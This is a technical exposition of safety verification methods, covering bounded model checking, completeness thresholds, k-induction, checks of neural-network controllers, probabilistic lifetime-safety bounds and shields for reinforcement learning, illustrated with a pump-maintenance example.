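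Init(*x*₀) ∧ T(*x*₀, *x*₁) ∧ … ∧ T(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ (¬*safe*(*x*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*safe*(*x*ₖ)).

The formula requires the run to begin in an initial state, follow possible transitions, and reach an unsafe state within *k* steps. A satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, then either finds such a run or proves that none exists.

Four on/off variables can encode the pump's 12 states, so a check with *k* = 11 has 48 variables. If the controller may skip a service, the solver finds the failing run *s*, *d*1, …, *d*10, *f*. With *k* = 10 it finds no failing run, which rules out failure only up to step 10. For this reason, *Synthesizing Update Schedules with Game-Based Extension of Bounded Model Checking* (2026) calls the method "inherently incomplete for unbounded reasoning".

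Biere and colleagues count "always safe" as established on a finite prefix only if the last state can lead back to an earlier one, so that the run can repeat safely forever. LTLf does not require such a loop. A safe loop still shows only that one run can stay safe, not that all runs do.

One of their tests checked that a circuit giving several users exclusive access to a shared resource eventually acknowledges every request. They didn't know how long a counterexample could be, so they showed only that there was none of length *k* = 5 or *k* = 10. For 15 users, one solver took 1 second for *k* = 5 and 168 seconds for *k* = 10, and another took 27 and 1,992 seconds. When they removed some assumptions so that the rule no longer held, both solvers found a counterexample within about a second.

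### When "none up to *k*" is enough

A completeness threshold is a number of steps such that, if no run violates the property within that many steps, no run ever does. *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2004) points out that the smallest threshold is 0 if the property holds and otherwise the length of the shortest counterexample. Finding the smallest threshold is therefore at least as hard as checking the property itself. In practice, engineers look for a larger threshold they can derive from the model's structure.

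For "always safe", one such number is the largest distance from the initial states to any reachable state, where distance is the length of the shortest path. If an unsafe state is reachable, the shortest path to it is no longer than this. For the pump with a controller that may skip, the number is 11, the distance from *s* to *f*. In a model with *n* states, it is at most *n* − 1.

Checking that a run eventually reaches a goal requires a different threshold. A run that avoids the goal forever must enter a loop, so the check has to cover the longest path that doesn't repeat a state. For general LTL formulas, Clarke and colleagues combine the model with an automaton for the negated formula and derive a threshold from the paths in the combined system.

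The longest shortest path is hard to compute when the model is a set of variables and rules. To confirm that *d* steps are enough, a tool has to show that for every path of *d* + 1 steps there is a path of at most *d* steps to the same state. An ordinary satisfiability solver can't directly handle this combination of "for every" and "there is". It can handle the longest path that repeats no state, which is also a valid threshold for "always safe" but may be far longer than the longest shortest one. If every state leads directly to every other, the shortest paths have one step, while a path without repetition can pass through all the states.

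The threshold can also be too large to use. Suppose a 30-bit counter starts at 0, increases by 1 at each step, and fails at its last value, 2³⁰ − 1. It fails at step 1,073,741,823, which takes 34 years to reach at one step per second. A check up to step one million would miss the failure, and a formula long enough to reveal it would need about 32 billion variables. The backward calculation would remove one value per round, so it would also take about a billion rounds. Clarke and colleagues name counters as the main cause of extremely long paths in hardware. Many circuits don't have this problem, and they cite a 2002 study in which about a quarter of the components had a longest shortest path of fewer than 20 steps.

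### Proving safety by *k*-induction

A tool can sometimes prove "always safe" without knowing a threshold. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a method now known as *k*-induction, which has two parts:

1. Base case: every run from an initial state is safe for its first *k* states.
2. Step: whenever *k* states in a row are safe, the next state is safe too.

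The base case covers steps 0 to *k* − 1. The inductive step then covers step *k* and every later step. Both parts are finite formulas that a solver can check.

The inductive step has to hold for sequences that begin in any state, including states the system can never reach. A controller that services the pump at every time step keeps it in *s*, so the base case holds for every *k*. But with *k* = 1 the inductive step fails, because *d*10 is safe and the next state is *f*. With *k* = 10 it still fails, because the ten states *d*1 to *d*10 are all safe before *f*. With *k* = 11 it succeeds, because this controller never skips service, so no transition leads into *d*1. This proves the pump stays safe forever.

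Sometimes no *k* is large enough. Suppose the model also includes a storage state *r*, where a worn pump can stay for any number of steps before it enters the chain at *d*1. The controller never puts the pump into storage, but the solver can still construct a sequence in which the pump stays in *r* for as long as necessary, passes through the chain and fails, so the step is false for every *k*.

Sheeran and colleagues solve this problem by considering only sequences that don't repeat a state. The longest safe sequence before a failure then has 11 states (*r*, *d*1, …, *d*10), so the step succeeds with *k* = 12. In a finite system, the restricted method proves every true safety property for some *k*, although it may be impractically large. The solver also has to check that all states in the sequence are different, which takes about half a million comparisons when *k* = 1,000.

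Another solution is to add an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every transition preserves. For the pump, "the state is *s*" is true at the start, and servicing keeps it true. If the solver considers only states where this invariant holds, *k* = 1 is enough, whether or not the model includes *r*.

An invariant can greatly reduce the *k* that *k*-induction needs. Suppose the 30-bit counter returns to 0 after 999, so it never reaches its last value. The values from 1,000 upwards are unreachable, but they still form a safe sequence of more than a billion states that leads to the failure, so plain *k*-induction needs a *k* of more than a billion. With the invariant "the value is at most 999", *k* = 1 is enough. Bounded model checking to depth 999 would also work, because every reachable value appears within 999 steps.

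Finding a useful invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every system. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) combines k-induction with invariants in ESBMC, a tool for checking C and C++ programs.

### Checking neural-network controllers

A learned controller is usually a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs an action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that most verification tools check only one decision at a time. For example, a tool may prove that a robot never chooses "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead. Only three of the methods in their comparison cover more than one step.

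A one-step check is enough if the designer already has an invariant set. For the pump, the tool needs to prove only that the network always chooses to service in *s*. *Vancomycert* (2026) reports that the VerSAILLE method uses this idea for aircraft collision avoidance. Engineers first prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the aircraft safe forever, then check that the network chooses only permitted actions.

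Without an invariant set, a verification tool has to follow the network and its environment over many steps, and approximation errors build up as they do in Wang and Zhu's proofs. *Vancomycert* gives this as the reason tools such as NNV and VeriSig 2.0 can only verify finite horizons. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying such systems, also defines the system with a fixed number of steps.

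*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example of how the errors grow. The example network has one memory value, which starts at 0 and always stays 0. A fast approximate method shows only that the value is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so it can't prove that the value is at most 2 after three steps. An exact method can, because it takes into account that the same inputs both raise and lower the value. It also shows that a value of 0 always leads to another 0, an invariant that covers every later step.

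Hosseini and colleagues combine bounded model checking with searches for loops and invariants. Of the three, only an invariant can prove "always safe". On standard reinforcement-learning environments with one or more agents, their method was faster than earlier ones on every bounded rule, by up to a factor of ten, and could also verify some unbounded rules. But they prove that no algorithm can decide all unbounded rules for such systems, whose states contain real numbers. So no algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for every such rule, because checking each rule up to its threshold would decide it.

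An older study, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), shows that checks become harder as *k* grows. One of its test cases was Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The network had only 30 inputs (three measurements for each of the ten most recent decisions), one hidden layer of 48 neurons and one output.

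Amir and colleagues proved that the network eventually raises the sending rate if conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. They adapted *k*-induction to "eventually" by showing that no *k* states in a row can all lack the desired decision, wherever the sequence begins. The proof for excellent conditions needed *k* = 2 and took a few seconds on a six-core desktop, while the one for poor conditions needed *k* = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

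These proofs give a stronger guarantee than the original rules, which required only that the network eventually lower the rate under poor conditions. If no five states in a row lack a decrease, the network lowers the rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions under those conditions, in every run. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) later implemented both bounded model checking and *k*-induction in another tool for learned controllers.

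For systems with continuous states, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, combine *k*-induction with a barrier certificate. This is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state, and it must meet four conditions:

- *B* is at most 0 in every initial state.
- *B* is above (*k* − 1)ε in every unsafe state.
- *B* rises by at most ε per step, as long as it is not already above (*k* − 1)ε.
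- If *B* is at most 0, then *k* steps later it is no higher than it was.

With *k* = 3 and ε = 1, for example, *B* may rise from 0 to 1 and then to 2, but it must be back at 0 or below after the third step. *B* is above 2 in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. An ordinary barrier certificate is the case *k* = 1, where *B* cannot rise from one step to the next.

Wooding and colleagues train a neural network to represent *B*. A solver then checks the conditions for all states, not just those in the training data. If the solver finds a state that violates a condition, they add it to the training data and retrain the network. The number *k* limits only how long *B* may stay above its starting value, and the guarantee has no time limit.

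### A proof covers only its model

A completeness threshold applies only to the model it was computed from. Suppose a software update adds the 30-bit step counter to the pump's controller, and the controller crashes when the counter reaches its last value. A check of 11 steps was complete for the old model, but a complete check of the new one requires more than a billion.

A missing transition can be just as serious. For example, the model may omit the rare damage done by grease A. If grease A is the only one available and the designer adds this transition from *s* to *d*1, the backward calculation gives the same sets as before up to *W*₁₀ = {*s*}. The next round removes *s* too, because both servicing and skipping can now lead to *d*1, which is no longer in the set. *W*₁₁ is therefore empty, and no policy can guarantee safety.

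Wooding and colleagues derive the system's equations from one recorded run and a list of mathematical terms that might appear in them, so they do not need a complete model in advance. The basic version of their method assumes that the recording is free of noise and that the list contains every term that matters. If a term is missing, the solver may accept a certificate that is wrong for the real system.

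The model also includes the controller, so a proof about one controller may not hold for a retrained copy. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some copies reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and others to the absolute size of the measurements. As a result, the conditions under which a copy failed to lower the sending rate differed from copy to copy.

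Designers can guard against some of these errors by including every transition they cannot rule out. If a fixed controller is safe in a model with extra transitions, it is also safe in the real system, because every real run is also a run of the model. But in the pump example, including even a one-in-a-billion chance of damage during servicing leaves no acceptable policy, because the calculation ignores how likely each transition is.

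## What survival to a horizon says about later failure in random systems

A designer who can accept a small risk needs probabilities, which the backward calculation ignores. A bounded test or objective gives the probability of staying safe up to step *H*, which can be much higher than the probability of staying safe forever.

### The late-failure gap

For a policy π, let V_H(π) be the probability of staying safe up to step *H*, and V(π) the probability of staying safe forever. The late-failure gap is the difference between them:

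V_H(π) − V(π) = P(the first failure comes after step *H*).

Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001 at each step. It survives 100 steps with probability 0.905, 1,000 steps with probability 0.368 and 10,000 steps with probability 0.00005. It survives forever with probability 0, so the probability that it survives 100 steps and fails later is also 0.905.

A survival rate of 0.905 at step 100 is compatible with any probability of never failing from 0 to 0.905. If a system fails at step 1 with probability 0.095 and never afterwards, its probability of never failing is also 0.905. Extrapolating from step 100 to step 1,000 requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time, such as a constant risk per step. Constant risk is the wrong assumption for the pump after a skipped service, because the risk is zero for ten steps and then failure is certain.

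For any fixed policy, the gap tends to 0 as *H* grows, because every run that fails does so at a finite step. But V_H alone does not determine how large *H* has to be to make the gap small.

### When the surrogate prefers the wrong policy

Suppose policy A stays safe up to step *H* and is then certain to fail, while policy B fails at step 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays safe forever. Under the bounded rule, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99, so A ranks higher. Over an endless run, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.99. Both policies are possible for the pump if the controller can choose the overhaul described earlier. A services the pump, then skips servicing late enough that the failure comes after *H*, while B overhauls the pump at step 0.

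A lead at step *H* is reliable if it is larger than the leader's own late-failure gap. A's lifetime score is then still above V_H(B), which B's lifetime score cannot exceed. In the example, A leads by 0.01 but has a gap of 1.

Such reversals can happen at every horizon, even though in a finite MDP the best *H*-step score converges to the best lifetime score. To see the convergence, let *r*ₖ(*x*) be the lowest probability of failing within *k* steps that any policy can achieve from state *x*. It is 1 in a failure state, and in every other state *r*₀ is 0 and

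*r*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = min over actions *a* of Σ P(*x*, *a*, *x*′) *r*ₖ(*x*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *x*′. These values rise with *k* towards a limit *r*. In each state, some action keeps the expected value of *r* unchanged. A policy that always takes such an action has failed by any given step with probability at most *r*(*x*), so *r*(*x*) is also the lowest possible probability of ever failing.

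Engineers call this calculation value iteration. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stopping it early gives only a lower bound on the risk, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. For the pump, the calculated risk in *d*1 is still 0 after nine rounds and becomes 1 in the tenth.

The best scores converge, but a policy that achieves the best score over a finite horizon can still have a low lifetime score. For the pump, the best 100-step score and the best lifetime score are both 1. The policy that skips at step 90 also has a 100-step score of 1, but its lifetime score is 0.

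This cannot happen at long horizons if the designer considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state. A finite MDP has finitely many such policies, and at least one of them is optimal for "always safe". For any chosen tolerance, a long enough horizon therefore brings every such policy's *H*-step score within that tolerance of its lifetime score. The policy with the best *H*-step score then has a lifetime score within the same tolerance of the best possible.

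### A horizon that is long enough

Once the designer fixes such a policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. Suppose the chain has *n* states and its smallest positive transition probability is *q*. A run is undecided if it has not failed but still could.

From any undecided state, some path leads to failure. The shortest such path repeats no state, so it has fewer than *n* steps, each with probability at least *q*. An undecided run therefore fails within the next *n* steps with probability at least *q*ⁿ. Dividing *H* steps into blocks of *n* gives

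P(undecided after *H* steps) ≤ (1 − *q*ⁿ)^⌊*H*/*n*⌋,

where ⌊*H*/*n*⌋ is the number of complete blocks. A run can fail after *H* only if it is undecided at *H*, so the late-failure gap has the same upper bound.

For *n* = 5, *q* = 0.1 and a gap of at most 0.01, the formula requires 460,515 blocks, or about 2.3 million steps. Adding a sixth state would raise the number of steps to about 28 million.

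The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case, in which the only route to failure passes through every state with the lowest possible probability at each step. Even then, the route has only four steps, so using blocks of four reduces the requirement to about 184,000 steps. A five-state chain close to this worst case moves one state towards failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the start. Its gap falls below 0.01 after about 51,000 steps. If each of the four working states instead leads directly to failure with probability 0.1, then 44 steps are enough.

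To use the bound, the designer must know that every possible transition has a probability of at least *q*, including transitions that have never appeared in the data. Samples alone cannot establish this, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish the look-alike environments.

The number *n* must also include the policy's memory. In the pump example, the policy that exploits a horizon *H* waits in *s* until step *H* − 10. If each clock reading counts as a separate state, its chain has *H* − 9 states for the pump in *s*, ten doomed states and one failure state, for a total of *H* + 2. All transitions are certain, so *q* = 1 and the bound guarantees a gap of 0 after *H* + 2 steps. But if the designer extends the horizon to *H* + 2, the new optimal policy's chain has *H* + 4 states, so the horizon is always two steps short of what the bound requires.

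### Recurrence time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures how long a system takes to settle. With probability 1, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. The failure state *f* is such a set by itself. The ε-recurrence time *T* is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of one such set at least twice. For an MDP, *T* is the largest value over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

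A run that has visited every state of such a set without failing will never fail, so each of these policies has a late-failure gap of at most ε at horizon *T*. The definition also covers formulas such as "infinitely often *a*", because it shows which states will recur.

For the original pump, *T* is 12, because a controller that skips immediately reaches *f* at step 11 and is there again at step 12. If the controller instead uses a grease that does damage once in a million services, the probability that the pump has failed reaches 99% after about 4.6 million steps, and *T* is at least that long.

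Perez and colleagues connect the states of a run by the transitions observed in it and look for a set that these transitions never leave. Two visits to each state are not quite enough for this. Suppose that states *a* and *b* can each repeat or lead to the other. The run *a*, *a*, *b*, *b* visits both twice but contains no transition from *b* to *a*, so *a* appears to be unreachable from *b*. Two complete rounds through all the states would avoid this.

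Their upper bound on *T* does count complete rounds:

*T* ≤ 2*n* · log(ε/2) / log(1 − *q*ⁿ).

For *n* = 5, *q* = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 5.3 million steps. It is larger than the earlier figure because the run must visit the recurring states twice, not just reach a point where its safety is decided.

Their learning algorithm, ω-PAC, takes *T* as an input. It treats every action it has tried fewer than *k* times as if it led to certain success, computes the best policy under this assumption, and follows that policy for *T* steps from the start. The assumption makes the policy explore actions it has rarely tried. The algorithm stops when it has tried every action at least *k* times in all the states the policy can reach within *T* steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum.

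With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε from the optimum is at most of the order of

|S|³|A|*T*³/ε⁴,

leaving out logarithmic factors. This is compatible with the theorem that "always safe" is not PAC-learnable, because *T* depends on the transition probabilities and the learner receives it in advance. If the decisive transition becomes a thousand times rarer, *T* grows about a thousandfold and the bound about a billionfold.

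In one experiment, an agent had to visit two cells of a small grid repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The combined model had 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and the algorithm ran for about 40 minutes. All the policies it returned were optimal, although the theorem only guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. In a second experiment, the algorithm ran 20 times for each of several values of *k* on a chain of eight states. Far fewer samples than the theorem requires were usually enough.

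### From positive probability to an invariant set

Another approach is to show that a system is likely to reach an invariant set in finite time and will then stay there. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) does this for systems whose state is a list of real numbers. The next state is *f*(*x*, *d*), where *f* is a known continuous function, *x* is the current state and *d* is a random disturbance. The disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same unknown distribution. The safe set *X* and the set *D* of possible disturbances are known, closed and bounded.

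Their central lemma states that two conditions are equivalent:

- There is a nonempty set *S* inside *X* such that, from every state in *S*, the system stays in *S* forever with probability 1.
- There is a state in *X* from which the system stays in *X* forever with probability greater than 0.

The first condition implies the second. For the converse, let V(*x*) be the probability of staying safe forever from *x*. Under the assumptions above, V reaches a maximum *m* somewhere in *X*. At such a state, *m* is the average of V over the possible next states, counting unsafe states as 0. No next state has a value above *m*, so with probability 1 the next state is safe and has value *m*. The same holds at every later step, so the states with value *m* form the required set.

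The system never leaves this set, so *m* is 1. Either some state is safe forever with probability 1, or every state eventually leads to failure with probability 1, so the best state in a system of this kind cannot have a lifetime safety probability of, for example, 0.6.

This may not hold if the safe set is unbounded. Suppose a machine that has survived to year *k* fails that year with probability 1/*k*², starting with *k* = 2. It then survives forever with probability 1/2. Older machines are safer, but no age makes failure impossible, so V approaches 1 without reaching it.

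Wu and colleagues also assume that disturbances near every point of *D* have positive probability. The lemma's first condition then holds exactly when there is a closed and bounded set *S* such that *f*(*x*, *d*) is in *S* for every *x* in *S* and *d* in *D*. An engineer can search for such a set without data, because the condition on *S* does not involve the probabilities of the disturbances.

Samples are needed only to show that the system is likely to reach *S*. The method looks for a function *h* that is at most 0 outside the safe set and that, for every sampled disturbance, grows by at least a factor γ > 1 per step from any safe state outside *S*. If *h* starts at β or more and cannot exceed *h*max outside *S*, then the system must reach *S* after at most

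*K* = ⌊log(*h*max/β) / log γ⌋ + 1

such steps. If *h* has *m* adjustable coefficients, (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *m*) samples are enough to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that *h* grows as required with probability at least 1 − ε from each relevant state. The system then reaches *S* safely, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)^*K*.

The paper's abstract gives this probability as 1 − ε, which is correct only for *K* = 1. For a lifetime safety probability of 0.95 with *K* = 5, ε must be about 0.01, which requires about five times as many samples as ε = 0.05.

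In one example, the safe set is a disk of radius 1. At each step, the system's distance *R* from the centre is multiplied by |0.5 + (0.4 + *R*²)*d*|, with *d* between −1 and 1 but usually close to 0. In the worst case the factor is 0.9 + *R*², so the system is certain to stay safe only if *R*² is at most 0.1, which covers 10% of the disk. With ε = 0.03, the samples extended the guarantee to about 87% of the disk, but the guaranteed probability falls with the number of steps needed to reach *S* from the starting point, from 0.97 for one step to 0.86 for five and 0.63 for fifteen.

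In this example, an earlier method by some of the same researchers guarantees safety for *N* steps with probability at least 0.97^*N*, which is less than 0.05 for *N* = 100. From a point 0.45 from the centre, the new method guarantees lifetime safety with probability at least 0.94, because its bound needs to account for risk in only two steps.

The table shows how much of the safe set the method covers in three of the nine systems tested, averaged over three runs.

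| System | Invariant set alone | Lifetime safety at least 0.8 | Lifetime safety at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| Six state variables | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

As with any invariant set, the guarantee depends on the model, so *D* must include every disturbance that can occur. The guarantee still holds if some disturbances in *D* never occur. Only the proof that an invariant set must exist requires every part of *D* to have positive probability.

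### Shields that limit lifetime risk

Some shields limit the probability of ever failing without using a horizon or a discount. They differ in how much the designer must know about the system.

The 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires the exact probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety. It uses them to compute a function β, an upper bound on the lowest possible lifetime risk in each state. β is 1 in a failure state, and in every other state some action must keep the expected value of β from rising. If the agent always takes such an action, the probability that it ever fails is at most the initial value of β, so a condition checked one step at a time bounds the risk over an endless run.

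For the pump, β can be 0 in *s* but must be 1 throughout the chain. Each chain state has only one successor, so its value must be at least as high as the next one's, and the last state's successor is *f*. This holds for a chain of any length.

The agent starts with a risk budget, for example 0.05. With each action, it chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be below its β. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state with probability 0.9 and to a state with β = 0.3 with probability 0.1. The second state needs a budget of at least 0.3, which uses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the 0.05. With the remaining 0.02, the agent can give the harmless state a budget of up to about 0.022.

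In tests on six simulated tasks, the shielded agent met the safety limit throughout training. In the four grid worlds with a top reward of 1, it finished at or near that reward. Two common methods that learn to respect a safety limit without a shield also became safe, but they did not learn to earn high rewards. The shield can ignore details that do not affect safety, such as the coins in a version of Pac-Man, though the part of that game relevant to safety still had more than 100,000 states.

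In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) also assume a completely known finite MDP. They prove that a shield with access only to the history and the proposed choice of action cannot always guarantee a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 without interfering with some safe policy.

In a version of their example, a run enters one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2. In either room, the agent can choose a safe action or one that causes certain failure. The risk limit is 0.5, so a policy can take the dangerous action in the first room only, or in the second only, and still meet the limit. A shield that permits both of these policies must allow the dangerous action in either room, so it also permits a policy that takes it in both and always fails. During a single run, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other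 room.

The budgets in the 2025 shield avoid this problem because the agent has to divide its risk before it enters a room. It can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both.

Heck and colleagues instead construct shields that are safe but may block some safe policies. One version assumes the worst about what the agent might have done elsewhere, and in their experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions. Another starts with the safest actions and adds choices from recorded runs, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The shield may update between runs but not during one, because updating during a run could let it allow the dangerous action in whichever room the agent entered.

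Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) remove the need for exact transition probabilities in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They use a simulator to sample each action in each state, calculate an interval for every transition probability, and make the shield safe for the worst values in these intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, the limit on lifetime risk also holds in the real system.

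But the designer still has to know either which transitions are possible or a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. If 20,000 services of the pump cause no damage, a 95% interval for the probability of damage extends from 0 to about 0.00018. At the upper end, endless servicing leads to failure with probability 1, so the shield cannot meet any limit below 1. This problem does not arise if the designer knows that servicing never causes damage. If the designer knows only that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,700 services without damage are enough to rule out damage at the same confidence level.

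The experiments used two versions of each of three tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to construct a shield. When a shield could be constructed, it met the required safety rate, and rewards improved as the intervals narrowed. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often led to higher rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. However, each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes would have no failures in 15 almost half the time.
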